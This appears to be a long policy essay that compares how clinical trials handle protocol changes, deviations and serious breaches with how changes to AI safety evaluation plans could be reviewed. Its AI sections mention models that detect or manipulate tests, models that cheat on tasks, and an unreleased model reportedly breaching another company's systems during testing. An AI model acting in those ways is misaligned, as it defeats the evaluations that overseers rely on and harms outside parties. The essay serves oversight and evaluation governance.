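The British authorities can also order a change to a trial. According to *Clinical trials for medicines*, they must tell the sponsor at least seven days before the change takes effect, and the sponsor has seven days to object in writing. After the final decision, the sponsor has 28 days to give notice of an appeal. If the change is substantial, the sponsor must then apply for approval of the change the authorities ordered. This seems redundant, although it does bring the trial documents up to date. Seven days is too long to wait in an emergency, so the power is more useful when the sponsor has already dealt with the worst danger and the authorities want something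 more.

In the United States, FDA can order a clinical hold, and the IRB can suspend its approval.

The opposite disagreement is possible but rarer. A sponsor may stop a drug after one death that probably had another cause, and patients who were doing well on it may lose their treatment. The authorities can refuse the later modification, but they cannot make a company run a trial it wants to end. Stopping a drug can also harm people, which is one reason the word "appropriate" in Article 54 matters.

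### The pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic put many trials in the flooded hospital's position at once. The World Health Organization declared the pandemic on 11 March 2020. FDA published guidance for trials on 18 March, and the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the heads of the national agencies published theirs two days later. Hospitals were barring visitors, and a routine trial visit could expose a cancer patient to the virus. Sponsors replaced visits with telephone calls, sent drugs to patients' homes and stopped recruiting.

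FDA allowed sponsors to make changes to limit exposure to the virus before the IRB approved them and before filing an amendment, provided they reported the changes afterwards. This was a broad reading of "immediate hazard". CHOP's examples concern a doctor and an unwell patient, whereas the pandemic guidance let a sponsor cancel visits for a thousand apparently healthy participants without showing that any one of them was about to catch the virus. The reading is still defensible, because the danger was real and arose because the trial required participants to travel to a hospital.

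Article 54 did not yet apply in Europe, but the older directive had a similar rule, and the European guidance referred sponsors to it. The guidance did not allow sponsors to plan in advance to waive parts of the protocol, or to enrol patients without the required tests and consent. Replacing a visit with a telephone call protects the participant, but skipping an eligibility test because the laboratory is closed only keeps recruitment on schedule and may put an unsuitable patient on the drug.

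Some of the permitted changes left gaps in the data. A nurse cannot take blood or measure lung function over the telephone, so a trial that relied on such measurements lost some of them. Emergency rules allow these gaps because the participants' safety comes first, and statisticians have to deal with the missing values later.

### What limits abuse

The exception in Article 54 exists to protect trial participants, which rules out most attempts to avoid a 49-day review by calling a change urgent. A new primary endpoint or a switch to a cheaper laboratory would not qualify, however urgent, because neither protects participants.

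When a change does relate to safety, the sponsor gains little by exaggerating its urgency. It must tell the authorities within days, while the events are recent and the people involved are easy to question, and it must apply for approval of any lasting substantial change. If it halted the trial for a safety reason, it cannot restart until that approval arrives, so a false emergency could delay the trial longer than an ordinary application would.

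The notice is a weaker safeguard than it could be. The European Medicines Agency has no guideline or template for what sponsors should submit with an urgent safety measure, and sponsors need not attach a document if their answers in the online form are complete. The EU database also accepts notices after the 15-day limit, although inspectors can treat the delay as non-compliance. A short explanation of why the change could not wait would make misuse easier to spot.

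Still, sponsors probably have more reason to delay urgent measures than to overuse them. By taking one, a sponsor alerts the authorities, and soon investors, that something may be wrong with the drug. In Rennes the problem was slow reporting. Limits on abuse don't stop a company from waiting for one more test result, which is why Article 54 imposes a duty to act.

Later review also cannot undo some measures, however soon it happens. Suppose a sponsor sees promising results halfway through a trial and moves everyone from the placebo to the drug, arguing that untreated patients are in danger. This may be right if the disease is deadly and the results are strong. But if the results were due to chance, by the time the authorities object a week later, the patients will have taken the drug and the trial will have lost its placebo group.

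## Classification errors and how they come to light

Because the sponsor classifies its own changes, the authorities usually discover a mistake only after the change has taken effect. They may learn of it from the sponsor, an inspection or the published results.

### Four mistakes and their traces

The classification error most likely to hurt someone is treating a substantial change as non-substantial. Suppose a protocol requires an electrocardiogram at every monthly visit because the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm. The sponsor cuts this to every third visit and records the change as a simplification of the visit schedule. In the EU, the authorities see only a line in the cover letter of the next application, which may come a year later. An inspector can find the error by comparing the two versions of the protocol in the trial master file, or by checking the patients' records, where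 two out of three monthly recordings are missing after the change. In the United States, the IRB has to approve even small changes, so its files may contain a change that FDA never received.

Sending a minor change for full review does less harm and leaves the clearest record, since the application stays in the EU database with its dates and any reviewer questions. Nobody is likely to investigate a sponsor for seeking approval to correct the layout of a table, because the delay mostly hurts the sponsor.

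A sponsor can also split a large change into small ones. Suppose a protocol admits only patients whose kidneys filter at least 60 millilitres a minute. The sponsor lowers the limit to 55 in March, 50 in June and 45 in September, and classifies each step as non-substantial. EU sponsors should judge such steps by their combined effect, which here is to lower the limit by a quarter. An inspector who compares each version with the one before may miss this, but a comparison with the first authorised protocol shows it. Minutes or emails may also show that the sponsor wanted 45 from the start.

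Sponsors can also misuse the urgent route, which exists only to protect participants. A sponsor that is behind on recruitment might drop a breathing test at screening and report this as an urgent safety measure, on the grounds that the test leaves some patients short of breath. An inspector can check this explanation by finding out whether any doctor had reported breathlessness, and whether the sponsor had known about it for months without acting. Under FDA's draft guidance *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), a change made before IRB approval should also appear among the trial's deviations, even when the emergency is real.

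### Changes and deviations

A **deviation** is a failure to follow the protocol, such as when a nurse forgets a blood test or a patient misses a visit, whereas a change alters the protocol itself. FDA's regulations do not define "deviation", so the draft adopts an international definition that covers any departure from the design or procedures in the protocol. Most deviations are unintentional, and people often discover them only afterwards.

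FDA calls a deviation "important" if it might significantly affect the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Giving a patient the wrong dose or failing to measure the primary endpoint is important, but a visit slightly outside the permitted dates usually is not. Investigators should report all deviations to the sponsor, and the important ones to the IRB as well, if possible as soon as they find them.

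According to FDA, a change is also a deviation if the IRB has not approved it and the sponsor has not submitted the amendment. In the case of the missing electrocardiograms, the staff followed the newest version of the protocol exactly, so a monitor who compares the patients' records with that version will find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, the monitor has to check whether anyone approved that version.

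### When exceptions become an amendment

Some deviations are deliberate. The 2012 *Recommendation on Protocol Deviations* from SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, gives several examples. In one, a trial accepts people aged 20 to 60, and the investigator enrols somebody who turned 61 a week before screening. In another, patients must stop their old medicine for 14 days before the trial, and the investigator accepts 12 days because of a planned holiday.

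SACHRP concluded that a planned exception to a protocol is a change to the research, even if it happens once and the protocol's text stays the same. The investigator therefore needs the IRB's approval first, though expedited review is often enough. If the investigator doesn't ask, the exception is an intentional deviation rather than an approved change. The committee treated unavoidable departures differently. If a patient calls to say that a snowstorm will make her miss tomorrow's visit, it makes little sense to ask the IRB for permission, because she will miss the visit even if the IRB refuses.

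FDA and the federal office that oversees government-funded research already held this view of planned exceptions in 2012, but SACHRP found that many researchers did not know this, and it asked for a clear public statement. FDA's December 2024 draft includes such a statement, which says that an investigator should get the sponsor's approval and must get the IRB's, unless participants are in immediate danger. The document was still a draft when *Protocol Deviations* (Shah, 2026) discussed it in March 2026, and FDA's web page still marked it as a draft that August. The duty to get the IRB's approval comes from existing regulations, so it applies whether or not FDA finalises the draft.

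Repeated exceptions of the same kind can change what a trial measures, even if each one has little effect. Suppose a blood pressure trial with an age limit of 60 enrols 200 people, including 30 older people admitted as exceptions. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in the younger group and by 2 in the older one, the average effect is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 2, or 8.8 points. Doctors who read the protocol will take 8.8 as the result for people up to 60, when the correct figure is 10. The exceptions have in effect raised the age limit, but no reviewer has considered whether the drug is safe for the older group or whether the sample is still large enough.

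Approving exceptions individually can hide a change that needs a protocol amendment. If a trial runs at fifteen hospitals with separate IRBs, each board may see two patients slightly over the age limit and reasonably approve both, but only the sponsor sees all thirty. For this reason, FDA asks sponsors to consider whether requests for exceptions show that the protocol needs an amendment, so that all investigators follow the same rule. FDA sets no number of exceptions at which an amendment becomes necessary. A sensible test is whether adopting the exceptions as a new rule would have needed one. For example, a phase 3 trial would need an amendment to raise its age limit enough to alter its population significantly.

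The British regulator is stricter about this practice. MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol* (2026) classifies widespread and uncontrolled waivers of the entry criteria as a serious breach if they harm participants or significantly affect the trial's scientific value.

FDA and SACHRP both prefer to prevent the problem by building flexibility into the protocol. For example, a sponsor that expects holidays can allow a break of 12 to 16 days from the old medicine, so nobody has to ask for an exception.

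### Disagreement about the same change

SACHRP reported "wide divergence" among institutions, sponsors, investigators and IRBs in how they defined and reviewed deviations. It gave no figures, so the report does not show how often two of them would classify the same change differently. One could measure this by giving several sponsors and committees the same fifty descriptions of changes and counting how often their classifications match.

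The review company Advarra wants an IRB to review a site's new telephone number, but SACHRP thought that the IRB's office staff could handle such a change without the board.

The 2024 draft leaves some such questions open. RAPS (2025) reported that AdvaMed, a trade association for American device makers, had asked FDA to clarify what "data quality" meant and when a data quality problem would count as an important deviation. If companies that run trials every year are unsure, two of them could easily classify the same problem differently in good faith.

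### Reports of serious breaches

Article 52 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires a sponsor to notify the countries concerned of a serious breach of the Regulation or of the current protocol. The sponsor must do this without undue delay, and no later than seven days after becoming aware of the breach. A breach is serious if it is likely to significantly affect participants' safety and rights or the reliability and robustness of the data.

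The test for a serious breach in Article 52 is almost the same as the definition of a substantial modification. A sponsor that makes a substantial change without approval breaches the Regulation, and the breach will usually be serious because the change was likely to have a substantial impact. It is less clear whether the breach is serious if the change was an improvement, such as a new rule excluding patients with liver disease. Article 52 does not say the effect has to be harmful, so a careful sponsor would report the breach.

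The table gives six cases from the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline for the notification of serious breaches of Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2023).

| What happened | Serious breach? |
|---|---|
| A site used an old version of the protocol and enrolled six of ten patients without a brain scan that the current version required | Yes |
| A site did not pass on updated patient information until two or three months after its approval | Yes, if this was systematic or the update contained key safety information |
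| A computer fault revealed to all trial staff which treatment half the patients in one group were getting | Yes |
| A laboratory spoiled the blood samples of a whole group, so the sponsor had to recruit more people | Yes, because extra people took the drug unnecessarily |
| One patient took a drug two days past its expiry date, but it was stable and did no harm | No |
| A visit took place on a slightly different date | No |

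In the first two cases, the sponsor got the change approved, but the site did not carry it out. The scan was meant to screen out patients whose cancer had spread to the brain.

The European Medicines Agency says that systematic dosing errors can be a serious breach even if they harm nobody, and that correcting an error does not remove the duty to report it. Sponsors do not have to report mere suspicions, but a sponsor with good evidence of a breach should report it first and then continue investigating.

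The weakness of Article 52 is that it again relies on the sponsor's own classification. A company that honestly believed its new visit schedule was a minor change will not regard it as a breach. The agency's guideline provides some protection where a contractor handles breaches for the sponsor. If the two disagree and the sponsor decides not to report, the sponsor should document both opinions and its reasons, which leaves a record for inspectors. In the UK, an investigator who thinks the sponsor has wrongly failed to report a breach should consider reporting it directly to the regulator.

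Since April 2026, the UK has defined a substantial modification partly by its effect on participants' rights. But the duty to report serious breaches, which MHRA notes has not changed, still refers to participants' safety and "physical or mental integrity", or to the trial's scientific value. A sponsor that moved medical records abroad without approval might therefore have made an unlawful substantial modification without committing a serious breach.

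### Inspections and corrective measures

After a serious breach, an EU country may accept the sponsor's plan for putting things right, or it may send inspectors. Under Article 77, it can also suspend the trial, revoke its authorisation, or make the sponsor modify any aspect of it. Unless the country has to act immediately, it first asks for the sponsor's opinion, which is due within seven days. In the electrocardiogram example, a country could make the sponsor restore the monthly recordings, but the data from the missed recordings would still be missing. The country's assessment of the breach becomes public, so other people can learn of the mistake.

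The British regulator has a similar range of responses. An inspector may log the report and review the case at a later inspection. In a serious case, the inspector can refer a doctor to the General Medical Council or pass the matter on for possible criminal investigation.

Under FDA's 2008 manual, as quoted by SACHRP, inspectors in the United States should determine whether each protocol change has a dated amendment, whether the sponsor knew of changes that the investigator initiated, and whether the IRB and, where applicable, FDA approved the change before it took effect. At the end of a visit, the inspector can hand over a list of objectionable observations. If FDA finds the reply inadequate, it can publish a warning letter requesting a further response within 15 business days and threatening regulatory action if the investigator does not correct the problems. CITI Program's *Avoiding FDA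 Warning Letters* lists poor IRB oversight, including failure to report changes, as one of the main issues in such letters.

### Two findings in Detroit

FDA's *Shirish M. Gadgeel, M.D* (2025) is a warning letter to an investigator in Detroit, and two of its findings concern departures of this kind in cancer trials. In one, a patient started treatment in August 2021 although a test report did not show what the entry criteria required. The investigator replied that the trial's medical monitor had discussed the case with him and advised that the patient should be eligible, but he acknowledged that there was no record of this advice. During the inspection, the current medical monitor said that the patient had not met the criterion. If the conversation took place as he described it, it was an informal exception that came to light only when an inspector compared the patient's file with the protocol.

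The other finding concerns the protocol's requirement that investigators take patients off the drug once their cancer had progressed. One patient's scans confirmed progression on 16 September 2021, but the patient received infusions on 12 October and 9 November. The sponsor did not agree to continued dosing until 23 November, and treatment stopped in January 2022.

The investigator argued that the protocol did not specify whether patients could continue after progression, and that later versions allowed it under certain conditions. FDA rejected both points. The version in force clearly required removal, and the option to continue first appeared in the version of 22 March 2023, sixteen months after the sponsor's agreement. The later amendment suggests that continuing may have been medically reasonable for some patients, but it could not authorise infusions already given.

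Almost four years passed between the October infusion and the letter of September 2025. FDA had inspected the site in August 2024 and took another year to publish its conclusions. It took similarly long in another case, sending *Naseem A. Jaffrani, M.D* (2026), a letter to an investigator in Louisiana, almost 14 months after the inspection. Such inspections can deter other investigators and warn people who use the data, but they come too late to protect the patients involved.

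### Outcomes that change on the way to publication

Changing a trial's outcomes, or endpoints, as in the painkiller example, can damage the data more than any other change. Anyone can look for such changes by comparing the published article with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues did this in *COMPare* (2019) for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015.

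For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial started and, if there was none, used the trial's entry in a public registry. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the article for them, another checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. A new outcome counted as correct if the article declared it as new, so the project measured only undisclosed changes. The team then sent the journal a letter about every trial with a discrepancy.

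| What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes that the article reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes that the article reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes that the article did not declare as new | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Letters that the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

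The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online. Only one article received a formal correction of its outcomes.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare changed outcomes. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with it. It also said it lacked space to print every planned outcome, which is hard to accept when the articles added so many unplanned ones. Its suggestion that readers could compare the documents themselves was not much more convincing, since the team needed one to seven hours per trial to do so. Editors at *Annals* objected that plans are sometimes wrong and that researchers may have good reasons to depart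 from them. They are right, but CONSORT allows such changes and only requires authors to disclose them.

A switch between outcomes can look small, as it did in a dispute over a hepatitis trial. The trial had planned to report whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The *New England Journal* insisted that the article contained this result, but the figure it cited came from the fourth week of a twelve-week treatment. A drug could do well on that measure without curing anyone.

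The 87% is not a rate of unlawful changes, because many of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes and the team did not check whether an authority had approved the changes. A sponsor could have obtained approval for a new endpoint and then failed to mention it in the article. The sample was also small, covering six weeks of articles in five journals, with only three trials from the *BMJ*.

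Other trials provide similar evidence, though. A 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite covered 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of those studies also examined whether the discrepancies favoured statistically significant outcomes, and found that they did in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes the researchers had measured.

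Public records do not always show what the original plan was. For one trial published in *Annals*, the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. For 38 of the 67 trials, the team found no public protocol from before the trial began, so an outside reader could not have checked the full plan.

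## What carries over from trials to AI evaluation plans

An AI developer can also change a test after seeing the results, and a reader who knows only the published score will not notice. Trial rules suggest ways to handle such changes, but the rules carry over only where an AI evaluation works like a trial.

### Matching the parts

| In a clinical trial | In an AI evaluation | Where the match is loose |
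|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer | The developer often decides what the reviewer may see |
| Medicines authority and ethics committee | Reviewer | The reviewer can rarely forbid anything |
| Investigator | Testers | The reviewer sometimes runs the tests itself |
| Protocol | Evaluation plan | Developer and reviewer mostly decide for themselves what the plan contains |
| Benefit-risk balance | Release decision | The developer weighs the benefits and risks itself |

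The benefit-risk balance carries over least well, because releasing a model is more like selling a drug than testing one, and the developer decides instead of an authority. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, its experts write a Risk Report that explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and one other officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The board has to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' models.

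The reviewer's role also varies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms of an arrangement from November 2026 between OpenAI and METR, a group that tests AI models. Under these terms, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities and revises its experiments as it goes. METR is therefore more like a trial investigator than a regulatory authority, and nobody outside the project checks its changes to the plan.

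### The two grounds, restated

The EU definition of a substantial modification needs little rewording. By analogy, a change to an agreed evaluation plan would be substantial if it is likely to have a substantial impact on either of these:

- the safety of people and systems that the test, or a release based on it, could affect
- the reliability of the evidence behind the release decision

Suppose the testers in the invented example move their hundred computer-intrusion tasks from an isolated network to machines with internet access, because the tasks run faster there. The scores may stay the same, but the model could now attack other people's computers. Models have done so during testing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,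 and that Anthropic found evidence of similar breaches by its own models.

Dropping the thirty slowest tasks endangers nobody during the test, but if the threshold stays at twenty solved tasks, a dangerous model is more likely to stay below it and pass.

The two grounds overlap because bad evidence can lead to a dangerous release. Keeping them separate still helps, because a reviewer can often see that a change weakens the evidence without having to predict who would misuse the model and how.

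### Five differences

It is illegal for an EU sponsor to raise a dose without approval, but a developer that departs from an agreed evaluation plan usually breaks only a promise. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the November agreements let OpenAI choose which staff one evaluator, Apollo Research, may speak to, and gave another, METR, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

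A voluntary reviewer has too little power to insist on approving many changes, because the developer can narrow or end the arrangement. Voluntary review therefore calls for lighter rules on prior approval, but also for stricter rules on disclosure, since publicity is most of the reviewer's power. Apollo's terms go some way towards such disclosure. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, including questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

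AI developers can see results sooner than many trial sponsors, which is a reason for stricter rules on changing AI evaluation plans. In many trials, nobody knows which patients got the drug until the end, so the sponsor cannot fit the analysis to the outcome. An AI test can produce a score within hours. If the model has a 22% chance of solving each of the hundred tasks, independently of the others, it will solve twenty or fewer in about 37% of runs and so avoid the extra safeguards. If the developer finds a fault in the software after every bad result and repeats the test, for up to three runs in total, the chance that at least one run passes is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%, even if the repairs make no difference.

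Anyone who proposes a change to an evaluation plan should have to disclose which results they have already seen. This rule is better than banning changes after the first results, because testers often find real faults by reading the results. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Adding those techniques would make the tests harder to pass.

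The model may also change while the test is running. A new drug requires a new trial, but developers keep training a model while others test it. OpenAI, for example, is giving METR several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run. A score applies only to the version tested, so the rules have to be stricter about identifying that version. Treating every checkpoint as a new drug would be unworkable, so Anthropic's 2024 policy set a threshold. It required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements after the main training. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both is a fourfold increase.

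Anthropic's policy also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which drugs cannot do. A change that makes a test easier to recognise could therefore weaken the evidence even if the tasks stay the same.

Frequent model releases are a reason to review changes faster. If a developer releases a model every six weeks and the reviewer takes the EU's 49 days to review a change, the decision comes after the next release. Some reviewers avoid this problem by not tying their reviews to releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies instead of single models, and METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically. This approach gives a general picture of risk, but it doesn't work when a release depends on one test.

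However, developers control their own timetables. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A developer that can hold back a model for its own safety work can also give a reviewer a week.

Finally, most of the people at risk are outside the test. The volunteers in Rennes had agreed to take part and doctors were watching them, but the staff of a hospital that criminals attack with the help of a released model never agreed to the risk. A test protects them only if its result is correct, so changes that affect the evidence deserve stricter treatment. The American rule that lets phase 1 sponsors change a design without an amendment if safety is unaffected would suit AI evaluations poorly, because these tests exist to inform decisions about safety.

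The rules can be lighter in another respect. Most AI tests have no human participants, so lengthening a test doesn't require a review of the burden on participants. An evaluation that uses people, for example to find out whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, is closer to ordinary human research.

### Existing rules for changing AI systems

The EU AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but with a different meaning. Article 3(23), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3*, applies it to changes to an AI system that is already on the market or in use. Such a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and if it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. SysArt, a vendor that advises companies on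 the Act, says they should check every model update and prompt change against this definition.

Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Trials treat prespecified changes similarly.

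Suppose a program that ranks job applicants adjusts itself every month to new data. The program needs no new assessment if the provider has described these adjustments and their limits beforehand. It does need one if the provider starts selling it to rank loan applicants, because that changes its purpose.

A clinical trial remains the same trial after a substantial modification. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, however, an AI system that is substantially modified should count as a new system, which is closer to what happens when a sponsor changes a trial's main objective. The Act's rule also applies to changes in the system, not the test, so a provider that replaces half the test questions but leaves its program alone has not made a substantial modification under Article 3(23).

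The EU's Code of Practice covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in other ways. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and not to AI systems built on those models. It concerns the framework that sets out how a company manages such risks and the Model Report on each model.

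OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the updating duties. OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for considering the risks acceptable. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether an update is due. It will not consider one necessary if the capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

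Suppose OpenAI discovers after a release that its test software had been cutting off the model's answers. The model has not changed, but the test results may no longer support the claim that it is safe, so the duty to update would arguably apply. If the testers found the fault before the release and changed the plan, OpenAI's rule would not settle whether anyone outside the company had to agree to the change.

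In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a **predetermined change control plan** with its application to market the device. Once FDA has authorised the device, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describing an earlier version of the recommendations).

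Suppose a device finds signs of stroke in brain scans. Its manufacturer might plan to retrain the software each year on scans from newer machines, test each version on 2,000 scans it has never processed, and release it only if it finds at least 90% of the strokes. FDA would have seen the planned change, the test and the threshold before the first retraining.

This comes closer to an evaluation plan than anything in the AI Act, because the manufacturer commits to a method of testing. But the plan exists to permit changes to the device, and it does not classify the changes that a manufacturer might later want to make to the test.

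### Developers' own rules

Anthropic once nearly had such a rule. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, relied on prespecified evaluations. The company later admitted that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with others, although one reading of the policy required it to update the policy first. It believed the new tasks made a stronger test. The October 2024 version resolved the ambiguity and dropped prespecified evaluations. Developers now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the dangerous capabilities, using whatever tests were best at the time.

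The July 2026 version has no rule on changing an agreed evaluation, but it does have one on safeguards. Anthropic will either follow the practices described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations, generally in a later report. These reports appear every three to six months, so an outsider may learn of a change long after it happened. Extending the rule to evaluations would be simple, because Risk Reports already have to describe the tests and their results.

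Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect. It still has to describe how significant each change is. In April 2026 it reworded the threshold for AI that automates AI research. On its website, Anthropic called the updates to the policy "minor" and said they did not significantly change its substance. In the policy's changelog, it gave broadly the same description but acknowledged that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes". Trial sponsors face the same difficulty when they classify their own amendments, although with Anthropic's policy anyone can compare the old and new texts.

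OpenAI's framework also sets rules for changing the framework itself. The legal department oversees changes, material changes go to two boards or board committees, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that may indicate a dangerous capability, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The framework has no procedure for changing a test or one of those scores midway through testing. OpenAI was rewriting its separate Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

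Google DeepMind's rule, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes it, applies once a model reaches an alert threshold. Company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council then review and approve the plan for responding. The rule does not cover how the company may change the test that produced the result.

Agreements with outside testers are currently the closest thing to a rule on changing an evaluation. METR may change its experiments freely within the agreed scope, but a further assessment, which OpenAI wants to be broader, has to wait until both sides agree on its scope. This creates two classes of change, separated by whether they go beyond the agreed access. A METR experiment changed to test something much easier than planned would need no new agreement if it stayed within scope. OpenAI told NPR that there is no common standard yet for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside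 the company.

### The case against borrowing from medicine

Anthropic's reasons for dropping prespecified evaluations make a good case against borrowing from trials, though the company does not mention medicine. Tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers, or may indicate danger well before a model is dangerous. The most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve each one was impractical. Trial outcomes such as survival or blood pressure will mean the same thing in three years, but a set of intrusion tasks may be too easy within months, and a developer that has to keep using it will get precise results from an outdated test.

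Reviewers are also scarce. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A team in that position has no time to approve routine software changes.

Another objection is that strict promises may not survive competition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. A developer that promised to seek approval for every substantial change and then ignored the promise under pressure would leave the public worse informed than if it had promised less.

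These are good arguments against fixing tests in advance and waiting months to change them. They are much weaker arguments against sorting changes into substantial and non-substantial ones, which medicine began doing partly because reviewers' time is limited. Trial rules also allow protocols to change, and an American sponsor can change one without waiting for the FDA to respond.

Anthropic's replacement of its autonomy tasks shows what a rule lighter than prior approval could add. The new tasks may well have been better, as the company believed, and prior approval might only have delayed them. But an outsider can judge whether they were better only by seeing the old tasks, the new ones, the reason for the switch and any results Anthropic had already seen. Writing this down takes perhaps an hour. The record matters more when the decision rests on an overall judgement than on a fixed score,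 because an overall judgement gives the developer more freedom to choose which tests to rely on.

The reply is less convincing on enforcement, because EU inspectors can demand a sponsor's trial master file, while a reviewer working under a voluntary agreement sees only the records the developer has agreed to share.

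## Which changes to an AI evaluation plan need which treatment

The trial rules suggest a way to sort changes to an AI evaluation plan, so that a reviewer with little time sees the ones that matter. The sorting rule below is a proposal argued from those rules, not established practice. Before changing an agreed plan, the testers would ask four questions in this order:

1. **Does the plan already provide for the change?** If it states both the trigger and the content, the testers make the change and record it.
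2. **Could the change alter the decision or expose anyone to a new risk?** If so, the testers need the reviewer's approval first.
3. **Does the reviewer need to know of it?** If so, the testers send a notice and carry on. If not, they enter the change in a log, which the reviewer can ask to see.
4. **Does it make a new evaluation, taken together with all the earlier changes?** If so, the developer and the reviewer have to agree on a new plan.

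A tester who has to stop a dangerous test at once should stop it first and answer the questions afterwards.

The first question can save a lot of work, but only if the plan is as specific as a trial protocol has to be. Suppose a plan limits each attempt to a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and lets the testers double the limit if more than 5% of attempts run out. If 8% run out, they can double it without asking. The rules for the very hard maths problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, are about as precise as a plan should be. Epoch AI ends an attempt at 1,000,000 tokens, makes the model submit an answer once it has used 660,000, and lets each piece of the model's code run for up to 30 seconds.

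The second question uses "could", whereas the EU definition of a substantial modification requires an impact to be "likely". A stricter standard is reasonable for testers because they can often calculate whether a change could reverse a decision, while a sponsor can only estimate how a new dose will affect patients. "Could" should cover only changes that would reverse the decision for some realistic result. It also covers changes that make the evaluation more cautious. For example, better prompts make a dangerous ability easier to find, but the reviewer may have agreed to the threshold assuming weaker prompts.

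The UK's category of important details is a useful model for the third question. According to the Health Research Authority's *Examples of modification types*, a new investigator at one site of a multi-centre trial belongs in this category, while corrected errors and changes in technical equipment are minor. The equipment example does not suit AI evaluations well, because their equipment includes the harness, and a new harness can change the score more than a new model does.

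The fourth question comes last because it concerns the whole plan. If testers replace computer-intrusion tasks with tasks that measure persuasion, the plan has a new main question. The EU would treat a clinical trial whose main question changed as a new trial.

### Sixteen changes sorted

The table applies the four questions to a plan that requires safeguards once a model solves ten tasks. "Approval" means approval before the change.

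| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer raises the decision threshold from 10 solved tasks to 12 | Approval | A model that solves 10 or 11 would no longer need safeguards |
| Testers count answers that the model got by cheating as solved instead of failed | Approval | The same answers give a different score |
| A new harness lets the model keep its reasoning between steps | Approval | The old harness may have hidden some of the model's ability |
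| Testers restart tasks that crashed before the model saw them | Record | The model gets no extra attempt |
| Testers skip the planned fine-tuning | Approval | Weaker elicitation may miss a dangerous ability |
| Testers cut the attempts at each task from ten to one | Approval | The model has fewer chances to succeed |
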